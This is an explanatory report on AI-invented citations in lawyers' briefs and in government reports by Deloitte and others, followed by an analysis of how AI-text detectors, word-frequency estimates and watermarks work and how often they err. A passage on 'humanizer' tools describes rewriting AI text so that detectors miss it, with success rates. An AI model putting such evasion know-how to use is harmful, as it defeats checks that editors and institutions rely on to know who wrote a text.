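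Known cases are very few compared with the apparent amount of AI use. Hicks cites a summer 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between academic years, said they used AI at work. Another survey she cites found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools. Charlotin, who has counted 2,334 decisions from more than three years, told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The quarterly count has fallen during 2026.

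These surveys don't measure how many briefs AI wrote, since a lawyer may use AI only to summarise documents or tidy up emails. But some lawyers surely have AI draft a brief and then check every case, as their firms' policies require. Opposing lawyers who look up the citations will find every case and have no grounds for asking who wrote the argument.

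## Government agencies and their consultants: reports with invented sources

A government department that commissions a report and the consultant that writes it both want the report finished and accepted. The law firm Boies Schiller could weaken its opponent's motion by finding errors in it, but nobody producing a consultant's report has a similar incentive to look for them. Invented sources have therefore tended to survive until publication, when academics, journalists and people with a stake in the subject find them.

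### From commission to publication

A report typically goes through five steps:

1. The department decides that it needs outside analysis and signs an order that sets out the work, the price and the payment dates.
2. The consultant's team does the analysis and drafts the report, often with comments from the department.
3. A partner, one of the firm's senior owners, approves the final version.
4. The department accepts the report and pays the last instalment.
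5. The department publishes the report or keeps it for internal use.

The consulting firm's partner is responsible for the quality of the work, but under a fixed fee, every hour spent checking footnotes reduces the firm's profit. The officials who receive the report mostly want to know whether it covers what they ordered. Many departments hire consultants because they lack expertise, so their staff are unlikely to recognise that a book in the footnotes doesn't exist. Once officials have accepted the report, they also have a reason not to check it, because finding an error would show that they had missed it earlier.

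Opposition politicians, unions and others affected by a report want to find its faults, but they can look for them only once it is public. The known cases all involve documents that people outside the department could read, so they can't show how often unpublished advice contains invented sources.

### Australia's review of welfare penalties

On 23 December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, to review its Targeted Compliance Framework. Under this framework, software automatically penalises people on welfare who don't meet their obligations, for example by pausing their payments. Deloitte had to check the software's code against the law and policy it was supposed to apply. The final report is dated 4 July 2025, and DEWR published it that month.

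Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book and knew it was outside her field. He found up to 20 errors in the report, including a false quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and alerted the media, according to the Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

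On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four academic works. Emails released by DEWR show that the newspaper sent more questions five days later, about the report's citations of court cases.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. Just before delivering the report, its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool that runs on OpenAI's models, for two jobs that they regarded as preparation for publishing:

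- They entered a summary of a court case brought by Deanna Amato and asked for a shorter one.
- They entered the list of sources and the draft citations and asked the AI to complete and format them in the required style.

The second request was for the AI to complete the citations as well as format them, which probably explains many of the false references. The false quotation may be a paraphrase from the first request that was mistaken for a quotation, as happened with the reporter at Ars Technica.

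Deloitte said that everyone on the team had been trained to use AI responsibly, including by checking its output against the sources. The team reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Sullivan & Cromwell's training failed in the same way.

DEWR had agreed to let Deloitte's team analyse the software's code with a ChatGPT-based tool that ran on the department's own systems, but it says Deloitte didn't tell it that AI had caused the faulty references. Deloitte apologised for the errors at once and described them as poorly transcribed citations. In a letter to the Department of Finance, it nevertheless claimed that it had told DEWR about their "nature and cause". DEWR denied this in a reply and asked Deloitte to correct the claim in writing. Deloitte later accepted that it had not initially admitted the AI use to DEWR, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte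 partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025).

A department can't tell the public about AI use that its consultant has concealed. A harmless-sounding explanation can also limit the search for errors. If a language model completed the references, an official has reason to check them all, but an official who is told that someone transcribed a few citations badly will check only those.

DEWR put a corrected version online on Friday 3 October, before a long weekend in much of Australia. More than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes were deleted and the reference list was rewritten, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the Australian Financial Review's coverage. A note in the new file includes the dates of both versions and an admission of errors in the citations and reference list. Willison's *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using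 AI* (2025) quotes part of the note.

The new version also disclosed AI use for the first time. Ars Technica reported that the disclosure concerned the tool for analysing code. But Deloitte said the faulty references came from the AI tools it used for the summary and the citations. Readers of the disclosure could therefore learn that AI was used in the project, but not how the false sources got in.

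DEWR replaced the corrected version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to the review's page.

### The refund and the inquiry into Deloitte's other work

Deloitte repaid A$97,587 of its A$440,000 fee, or about 22%, according to a press release from the Greens (2025), the party whose senators questioned officials about the contract. The repayment was the final instalment. In US dollars, the whole contract price was $290,000 and the refund, at the same exchange rate, was about $64,000. Many summaries mistakenly give the first figure as the refund, but Fortune (2025) correctly described a partial refund for a US$290,000 report.

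Deloitte apologised to DEWR on the day the newspaper first contacted it, but only for the "inconvenience". A fuller apology followed in October, when the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to DEWR's secretary, Natalie James, and accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). James told senators in December that she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check the AI's output, though she didn't know how many. An unnamed source told the Australian Financial Review that the partner responsible was "retiring" from the firm.

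The Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing, had learned of the errors from the media. It wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year to ask about the firm's work. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that officials told the Senate they were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers.

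On 27 October, Finance also asked Deloitte how it had made sure that similar errors didn't "remain undetected elsewhere". Within a month, an overseas newspaper had found more such errors.

### Newfoundland and Labrador

The government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with its shortage of nurses and doctors. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited several studies that did not exist, some of them attributed to real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte Canada told Fortune that AI had not written the report but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". It promised to correct the citations and stood by the report's recommendations.

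Using AI to find support for a claim is riskier than using it to format a source the writer has read. A writer who has already reached a conclusion and asks for a study that agrees with it may get an invented one, because a language model can easily compose a suitable title. Even if the study exists, it may have had no influence on the conclusion.

It was also the province's second such case in a few months. In September 2025, CBC News reported that the province's ten-year education plan, which academics led, contained at least 15 citations to works that did not exist. One matched a made-up example in a university's citation guide.

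In August 2026, *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reported that a watchdog had said it could not investigate Deloitte's use of AI in the health plan. It also reported that internal emails showed Deloitte had helped draft the government's response to The Independent's investigation.

Asking the consultant what went wrong is sensible because it knows how it produced the report, but letting it help write the public answer is much harder to justify. The government had paid for a faulty report and might have wanted money back, so its interests no longer matched Deloitte's. The public needed an independent account of the errors, but the emails suggest that the government and Deloitte worked on their defence together.

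### Wellington and Western Australia

In September 2026 the mayor of Wellington, Andrew Little, said that AI had generated "large chunks" of a NZ$435,000 Deloitte report on his council's staffing. According to *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026), the report counted some staff twice and overstated expenses by NZ$21.5 million. Deloitte had warned in the small print that the council needed to validate the report's assumptions and should not rely on it for decisions.

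Counting staff twice is weaker evidence of AI authorship than citing a nonexistent book, because people make that mistake too. The mayor's claim alone can't establish who or what wrote the text. Clients usually have no incentive to look for errors, but Little did, because he would have had to defend any cuts that followed from the report.

A larger dispute followed in Western Australia in October. The state had paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a cost-benefit analysis of merging three Perth universities, the University of Western Australia, Curtin and Murdoch. A Reddit user pointed out that the analysis cited sources that did not exist. Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reported that critics then attacked the whole analysis for flawed assumptions, "nice round numbers" and reference errors that looked AI-generated.

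Deloitte called the faulty references minor errors. The state told it to correct and reissue the report (Times Higher Education, *Revise and resubmit*, 2026). Guardian Australia then found mistakes in the appendix unrelated to the references, including a total of A$399 million for two costs that added up to A$659 million. The state wrote to Deloitte to speed up a refund (Stanciuc, *Western Australia seeks refund from Deloitte over flawed AI-aided report*, 2026). In November it suspended the firm from government work (Cedar News, *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI*, 2026).

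In this report, unlike the first version of the federal one, Deloitte disclosed that generative AI had helped to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The main fault was therefore the invented content, which the disclosure did not prevent. Anyone at the department who read that AI had helped to gather the research should have taken that as a reason to check the sources.

The state's website labels the analysis a 2025 report, so Deloitte may have written it before or during the federal scandal. Its errors therefore don't necessarily show that the firm had learned nothing from the refund a year earlier. The case shows that errors can remain in a finished report long after a firm has promised to do better. To find them, Deloitte would have had to review its earlier work, which Australia's Department of Finance had asked about in October 2025.

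Other large firms have had similar trouble with reports published in their own names, largely to advertise their expertise. By June 2026 KPMG had withdrawn a report on AI agents after the detection company GPTZero examined its 45 citations and found that some were fabricated and others mangled, according to Sherman (2026), in *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*. No client had paid for the report, so nobody could demand a refund. GPTZero has a commercial motive to publicise such cases, but anyone can check its findings by looking up the citations. Stanciuc noted that PwC also faced complaints in 2026 about AI errors in its reports.

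### Documents that governments produced themselves

Governments have also published invented sources in documents they wrote themselves. South Africa's withdrawn AI policy listed 67 sources, at least six of which did not exist. A department that drafts its own policy can't blame a supplier, but it has the same weakness as one that hires a consultant, which is that the draft is checked by people who work for the minister who wants to publish it.

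In May 2025, the White House released the "Make Our Children Healthy Again" report, which a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had prepared to explain the rise in chronic disease among children. The news site NOTUS checked the report's more than 500 references and found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, said she had not written the paper on teenage anxiety that the report attributed to her.

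The Washington Post then found that the web addresses of some references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. This leftover chatbot text is stronger evidence that AI was used for those references than a missing study would be. It doesn't show that AI wrote the report, since someone may have used a chatbot only to search for studies. The White House press secretary attributed the problem to "formatting issues", and the administration replaced the file.

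ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a report in which 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong. Researchers at a German university discovered this when they tried to follow the links, according to Der Spiegel. The agency said it had used AI for minor editorial revisions. Deloitte gave a similar explanation, and in both cases AI appears to have damaged references during what staff considered light editing. A wrong footnote may still refer to a real source, because the model can break a link by altering the page's address.

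Only a small share of the references in these documents were bad, about 9% in South Africa, 5% at ENISA and just over 1% in the US report. A reviewer who checked ten of the US references at random would have had about a 13% chance of picking a nonexistent study. A department that wants to rule out fake references therefore has to check all of them.

Some government documents have no references to check. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. She wrote in a footnote that body-camera footage showed an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a use-of-force report from a short description and several images.

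A use-of-force report is supposed to record what the agent saw and why the agent considered force necessary. ChatGPT had only the information the agent supplied on both points, so it had to fill any gaps with plausible details. Ellis wrote that using ChatGPT this way undermined the reports' credibility and might explain why they did not match the footage.

The AI use was discovered because the protesters and journalists had sued, which gave their lawyers a reason to obtain the footage and compare it with the reports. Without the lawsuit, the AI-written narrative would probably have remained in the file as the agent's own account.

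### What governments did afterwards

The responses differed more than the errors did:

| Document | Response |
|---|---|
| Australian welfare review | DEWR replaced the file twice; Deloitte refunded 22% of the fee and reportedly disciplined staff |
| Newfoundland and Labrador health plan | Deloitte promised corrected citations; a watchdog said it could not investigate |
| Wellington staffing report | The mayor criticised it publicly; Deloitte had not offered a refund when Cross reported the case |
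| Western Australian merger analysis | The state ordered a corrected version, sought a refund and suspended Deloitte |
| South African draft AI policy | The minister withdrew the whole draft |
| US children's health report | The administration replaced the file |
| US use-of-force reports | The judge treated the use of ChatGPT as a reason to doubt them |

Withdrawing a document is the clearest way to warn readers not to rely on it. South Africa could withdraw its policy easily because it was still a draft with no legal force. Withdrawing a report that a government has already acted on would be more awkward, because someone would have to ask whether the resulting decisions should stand.

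Replacing the file keeps a usable report available, but readers needed a copy of the original to see exactly what Deloitte had deleted from the Australian review.

In the Australian case, DEWR discussed repayment of the final instalment because that payment was for the delivery of the final report. Tying the refund to an instalment makes it fairly easy to agree on, since nobody has to estimate the harm, but its size then depends on how the contract divided the fee. If DEWR had paid half the fee on delivery, the same errors could have cost Deloitte more than twice as much.

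DEWR officials said in December 2025 that they might seek further repayments if Finance found that Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers. Finance also considered whether the errors were "significant events" under Deloitte's contract. Deloitte argued that the errors could not have a material adverse effect on the matters listed in that clause. This process is weak because the supplier is the first to judge whether its own mistake is significant.

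Suspension threatens future income, so it can cost a large firm far more than refunding one contract. In August 2024 the Department of Finance suspended the research company McNair yellowSquares from the same panel of consultants through which DEWR later hired Deloitte, according to a briefing the department released. The department then took 12 months to satisfy itself that McNair had dealt with its concerns.

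Under the Western Australian Government's *Debarment Regime*, the head of the state's finance department can suspend or debar a supplier, or accept an undertaking to improve instead. For a firm that sells to many departments, the choice between these outcomes may matter more than a A$166,000 fee. Suspending a large consultancy also leaves a government that relies on a few of them with fewer firms to choose from.

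None of these remedies directly helps people the report may have harmed. Welfare recipients had no contract with Deloitte and could not claim part of the refund. Researchers whose names appeared on invented studies received, at best, a corrected reference list.

### Whether the findings were really unaffected

Governments and consultants usually defend a faulty report by saying the errors did not affect its findings. DEWR said the substance of the Australian review and its recommendations had not changed. Deloitte Canada said much the same about the health plan, as did the Trump administration about the children's health report. In Western Australia, the government said it "had been told" that the errors did not affect the modelling or findings.

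The defence can be true. Deloitte's main task in the federal review was to compare software code with legislation and policy. If an engineer found that the code imposed a penalty the law didn't allow, citing a nonexistent book about the welfare state elsewhere in the report would not make that finding wrong.

But at least one fabrication in the Australian review was more than background. The report included a false quotation from the judgment in Amato, a case about robo-debt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. Deloitte was reviewing whether another automated welfare system complied with the law, and Rudge objected that the quotation misstated the law to the government. Even if no recommendation depended on the quotation, officials could have used it elsewhere.

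He also noticed that the corrected version sometimes replaced one fake reference with several real ones. If a claim had come from a real source and the AI had garbled the citation, Deloitte should have been able to restore that source. Citing five or six others instead suggests that someone wrote the claim first and looked for support afterwards. The claim may still be right, but the new references don't show how Deloitte reached it.

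Rudge's argument is persuasive for those passages, but it doesn't discredit the code analysis. Deloitte also used a language model for that analysis, which is more relevant to whether it is reliable. In its September letter, Deloitte said its team had reviewed the output of both the code tool and MyAssist and missed some errors, but it didn't specify whether any came from the code tool. An independent engineer could settle whether the code analysis is sound by repeating part of it.

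The defence is weaker in Newfoundland and Labrador. Fortune reported that Deloitte had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Such an analysis can rely on published studies to show that one way of recruiting nurses gives better value than another. Removing a study that doesn't exist should change the conclusion or leave it unsupported, unless Deloitte had other evidence.

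The US children's health report relied largely on cited research to support its claims about the causes of disease. Seven of the more than 500 studies it cited did not exist, which might not change its overall argument. But NOTUS also found real studies whose authors said the report had misrepresented their results. Correcting the nonexistent references could not fix those passages, and the press secretary's phrase "formatting issues" doesn't describe them.

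The wrong total in the Western Australian report is easier to test. If Deloitte's model added the two individual costs directly, the A$399 million figure was a misprint in the appendix and the result would stand. If the model used the printed total, it left out A$260 million of costs. Publishing the working spreadsheet would show which happened. Until then, the public has only an assurance that the government received from someone else, presumably Deloitte.

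Other critics had objections that correcting the references and sums would not answer. Lucas and Guthrie (2026), in *Magic pudding. Deloitte’s three-way $7B uni merger looks more like a takeover*, acknowledged that the controversy had centred on Deloitte's errors but also disputed the merger plan itself.

A department could test this defence as Springer Nature does with papers, by making the authors prove that the rest is reliable. It could ask the consultant to list every claim that relied on a false source and say what now supports it, then have an outside expert check the answers. Departments have instead mostly repeated assurances from the firm that made the errors or from their own staff.

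## How AI-text detectors work and what their verdicts prove

When an AI-written text has no invented sources or leftover chatbot text, its wording is usually the only published evidence of how the author produced it. AI-text detectors estimate from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text. The best commercial detectors now rarely flag ordinary human prose, but how much AI text they catch depends heavily on which model wrote it. Even a correct flag doesn't show what the author asked the model to do.

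### Classifiers trained on paired texts

Pangram, the detector in several recent disputes, is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, call their training method "hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors". It has four steps:

1. The developers collect human-written texts and have language models write a counterpart to each, on the same subject and at a similar length. This counterpart is the synthetic mirror. Because the subjects match, the classifier has to learn from differences in wording.
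2. They train the classifier on the pairs.
3. They run it on a much larger stock of human writing and collect the texts it wrongly flags. These are the hard negatives.
4. They generate mirrors of the hard negatives, add both to the training examples and train the classifier again.

Pangram's software divides a long document into segments and labels each one in the context of the whole. Pangram (2025) introduced four labels, ranging from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. Version 3.1 required at least 75 words, according to Pangram (2026).

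The percentage in a Pangram report is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI. Many people misread it as a level of certainty, as the essayist Freddie deBoer complains in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026). The report gives a separate confidence level, but according to the software's documentation, quoted in eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, this level "is not a calibrated probability estimate". The user therefore gets no figure for the chance that the verdict is right.

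Other detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model calculates how likely each word was, given the words before it, and the detector treats predictable text as more likely to be AI-written. GPTZero relies on this measure and on how much predictability varies through the text, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### Word frequencies in a large body of text

A word-frequency estimate gives the share of AI text in a whole collection, such as a year of abstracts, without classifying individual texts. It works because language models overuse certain words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" appeared 27.1 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 20.6 times as often.

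Suppose "notably" appears *h* times per million words in human writing and 27.1 times as often in AI-edited writing. If AI edited a share *a* of the collection, the expected rate is (1 − *a*)*h* + 27.1*ah*. If the rate in the collection is twice the human rate, *a* is 1 ÷ 26.1, or about 4%.

A single word can become fashionable for other reasons, so researchers combine many words and use texts published before ChatGPT to measure how often people use each one. The method can't judge a single document, as He and Bu acknowledge about their own version, because many people write "notably" without AI and many AI-edited abstracts don't contain it. These exceptions largely average out over 100,000 abstracts, but any one abstract may be an exception.

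### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's maker builds into the model's output. In one common design, before choosing each word, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary in half, then makes words from one half slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the halves and count how many words came from the favoured one.

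In 200 words of unmarked text, about 100 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about seven. A count of 140 would occur by chance less than once in 100 million texts. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance in style, and the probability of it occurring by chance can be calculated.

Watermark detection works only if the model's maker has added a watermark. Text from an unmarked model has no pattern to find, so a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote it. Rewriting the text also weakens the pattern. An editor or judge without the key depends on the maker to run the test.

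### Error rates in independent tests

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it labels as AI-written, and its miss rate is the share of AI-written texts it fails to flag.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), by two economists at the University of Chicago, is the most cited test of AI-text detectors. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in genres from novels to restaurant reviews, and had four language models write matching ones. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of the human news articles as AI-written, GPTZero flagged 1%, and RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, flagged 78%.

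The 0.08% calls for some caution because it comes from only 300 news articles, and because Jabarian and Imas tested each detector on the same texts they had used to set its cut-off score. It equals one error in 1,200 verdicts, presumably because they compared the 300 articles with each model's output in turn. Even a detector with a true error rate of 1% would make no errors on 300 human articles about one time in 20. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but that sample is also too small to rule out a 1% rate.

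Larger samples support a low false-positive rate. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, and it flagged five (0.10%). The test wasn't fully independent, because Emi and Spero of Pangram co-wrote the paper. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, and it flagged two.

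Miss rates are much less reassuring. Epoch AI tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026. They caught nearly everything that models wrote from a prompt of a few words. When the models had five passages by a real author to imitate, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the text overall and at least 24% of the scientific writing.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested how the release of new models affects detection. They had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite abstracts from a scientific journal, and submitted 400 rewrites per version to the detector Pangram 3.3.2. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human-written. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model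 tested.

| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, news only | Pangram | 0.08% | 0–0.3% |
| Jabarian and Imas, news only | GPTZero | 1% | 0–1.7% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% from a basic prompt, 10% when imitating an author |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% and 11% |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (3.8%) | 0.3% and 18% |
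| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 (0.02%) | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the model |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pangram 4 | 2 of 20,100 (0.01%) | 29% of non-English AI texts |

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to see whether constant updating would solve the problem. Running 23 detectors together, one for each model version, caught nearly every rewrite but flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false positives. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

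Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, and its successor may be better at detecting text from Muse-Glimmer. But other new models will follow, and an accuracy figure from before a model's release doesn't measure how well a detector catches that model's text.

### Short, edited and translated texts

A quotation or a single paragraph is a poor sample to test because a short passage gives a detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that, on passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews.

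Benchmarks and detectors can differ on how much AI editing makes a human text count as AI prose. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) points out that some benchmarks count it as AI prose once a model has changed about 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. If Pangram doesn't flag a lightly edited article, that result can therefore count as a miss in one test and as correct in another.

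A detector's false positive rate also depends on whether the user counts a "mixed" label as a finding of AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely called a human essay AI-written. Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels counted. GPTZero's rose only a little, but it rose about tenfold when its less confident verdicts counted too.

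Authors can also run AI text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites it to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas found that one such tool, StealthGPT, defeated GPTZero about half the time or more but had little effect on Pangram. Pangram did worse in later tests with other material. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught 78.5% of one humanized set. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), most of Pangram's high scores disappeared after the text was humanized. So detectors are better at catching people who don't try to hide their AI use.

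Translation can cause detectors to miss AI text or to flag human writing. Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and found that translation was far more likely to hide AI use than to cause a false positive. But Pangram reported slightly more false positives in version 3.3 on human writing that had gone through Google Translate. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. A flag on a translated article may mean only that software translated it.

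### Non-native writers

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2025) describes the best-known evidence of detector bias, a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had especially predictable wording, which suggests that the detectors treated limited vocabulary as a sign of AI writing.

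The two groups also wrote about different subjects in different settings. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided this problem by using 135,389 documents from an English editing service, each in both the non-native author's original and a version edited by a native speaker. Among the documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 openly available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%.

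Editing by native speakers cut one detector's flag rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%, and the worst detectors flagged nearly everything both before and after editing. If non-native phrasing had caused the flags, the editing should have reduced them. Some of what looks like bias against non-native writers is probably bad detectors flagging formal English in general.

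The older finding is still a reason to be wary of free detectors, especially those that measure predictability. The 61% figure doesn't apply to Pangram, which wasn't among the seven detectors and doesn't use predictability. But most of the reassurance about commercial detectors comes from their makers. Emi and Spero reported no bias against non-native speakers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, another detection company, found a significant difference only in texts under 300 words. The same work says the evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI is anecdotal so far.

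### How many flags are right

A detector's false positive rate is the chance that it flags a text a person wrote. The chance that a person wrote a flagged text also depends on how common AI text is, so a false positive rate of 0.08% doesn't mean that 99.92% of flags are correct. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a post by the organiser of a romance book community, mistakes Pangram's advertised false positive rate of one in 10,000 for the chance that a person wrote a flagged text.

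Take 100,000 newspaper articles, of which AI wrote 0.7%. This is the share that Russell and colleagues found Pangram flagging, in whole or part, in the news pages of three national newspapers. Suppose the detector catches 95% of the AI articles:

- AI wrote 700 articles, and the detector flags 665 of them.
- People wrote the other 99,300. At a false positive rate of 0.08%, the detector flags about 79 of these.
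- That makes 744 flags in total, of which 665 (89%) are right.

If the false positive rate were 1%, the detector would flag 993 human-written articles instead of 79, and only 665 of its 1,658 flags (40%) would be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of AI articles, *c* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is *pc* ÷ (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The result changes a great deal with *p*:

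| AI's share of articles | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.08% | 665 | 79 | 89% |
| 0.7% | 1% | 665 | 993 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.08% | 9,500 | 72 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

Missing AI articles also lowers the share of flags that are right. If a model wrote 0.7% of the articles and the detector catches only 20% of that model's articles, the detector flags 140 AI articles and the same 79 human ones. Only 64% of flags are then right, even though the false positive rate is still 0.08%.

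### What a flag proves about one person

The 89% applies when nothing else is known about a flagged article. An editor usually knows more, such as whether the writer has a long record of similar work from before 2022 or has already lied about something. The detector doesn't use these facts, which can greatly raise or lower the probability.

How much a detector's flag proves also depends on why the article was tested. Someone who scans thousands of articles and posts the one with the worst score will eventually post a false positive. If a reader tests a single article because it already sounded like a chatbot, that suspicion adds to the evidence, but it isn't independent of the score if the same phrases set off the detector.

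Running the same detector again adds no evidence, and running a second one adds some, but less than people tend to assume. If two detectors each flag one human text in 1,000 and their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same text for about one human text in a million. But an unusual style that misleads one detector may well mislead the other, in which case both could flag close to one human text in 1,000. Similarly, if a detector flags several texts by one author, the same unusual style may have caused every flag.

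The surrounding text can also change the verdict. Pangram classified a section of about 300 words from one of deBoer's essays as entirely AI-written, with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, Pangram classified all of it as human-written, again with high confidence. He says he wrote all of it himself. The results may differ because Pangram judges segments in context. One case can't show how often this happens, but an accuser who tests only a suspicious extract could get a different result than the full text would give.

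A detector can correctly flag text as AI-written, but it can't settle whether AI replaced the named writer's judgment or authorship. Pangram flagged opinion pieces and academic articles by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026) reports that he acknowledged using AI to make writing more efficient but said it was no "substitute" for his judgment or authorship.

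### The New York Times essay

On 25 November 2026 The New York Times published an opinion essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert, who argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted results from the detector Pangram that attributed over 70% of the essay to AI. Harrison Dupré ran it through Pangram for Futurism and got the same result. She also tested several of Alpert's other 2026 articles, and Pangram attributed over 90% of their text to AI. It classified a piece he wrote for the Times in 2012 as entirely human.

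Alpert denied using AI to write any of the articles. He said he had sometimes accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions, that the Times essay had gone through several rounds of revision with its editors, and that his style had changed since 2012. He suspected that some of the criticism was politically motivated. The Times did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

Pangram didn't flag the 2012 article, which makes it less likely that the detector mistakes his usual style for AI writing. The results for other outlets also make it harder to blame the Times's editors. But a writer's style can change in 14 years, and all the scores come from one detector. The scores give the Times good reason to investigate, but they don't prove that he is lying.

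The contributor rules that the Times issued in May forbid using generative AI even to "clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" writing, so the amount of AI use matters less. Using a generative grammar tool to rewrite sentences could break the rules, although ordinary spelling correction presumably would not.

### The Martello Journal's apology

The Martello Journal had more evidence when it apologised on 3 December 2026 for publishing a contributor's AI-generated work. Anonymous tipsters had analysed the contributor's stories, poems and website. They looked for constructions common in AI writing, ran the texts through detectors, and mixed in human writing to check that the detectors could tell the difference. The editors repeated these tests on the piece they had published, and two detectors, Pangram and Winston, each gave it a 100% AI result.

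The Martello Journal also asked for an explanation. The contributor denied wrongdoing and suggested that a grammar checker might have caused the result, but had no notes or drafts to show. The editors called it astronomically unlikely that two detectors would be wrong so consistently. They overstated the case by treating the detectors' errors as unrelated. Still, the tests on mixed texts and the lack of notes or drafts support the editors' conclusion considerably better than a single score would.

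The editors nevertheless refused to be "judge, jury, and executioner" and did not name the contributor, whose career was at stake. The contributor asked them to withdraw the piece, but they kept it in the journal, partly because their guidelines had not explicitly banned AI. This seems a fair response to strong but incomplete evidence. Readers learned of the problem, and if the editors are wrong, they have done much less harm than a public accusation would have.

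### Whether to act on a detector's verdict

Supporters of acting on detectors can point out that the alternative is usually an editor's hunch, which has no measured error rate. In *Sincerity and Artificiality*, Baskin (2026) rejects the common claims that the detector Pangram is unreliable and biased against writers from particular regions. He also denies that using it means outsourcing human judgment, since it doesn't measure a story's quality.

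Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, used Pangram in 2026 to screen a track for position papers and rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the track, without review. The track therefore had about 970 submissions. If Pangram's false positive rate matched the 0.02% they measured on abstracts, it probably flagged no human-written papers. At a rate of 1%, it would have flagged about eight. The conference's decision is therefore defensible if the low rate also holds for position papers, which are a different kind of text.

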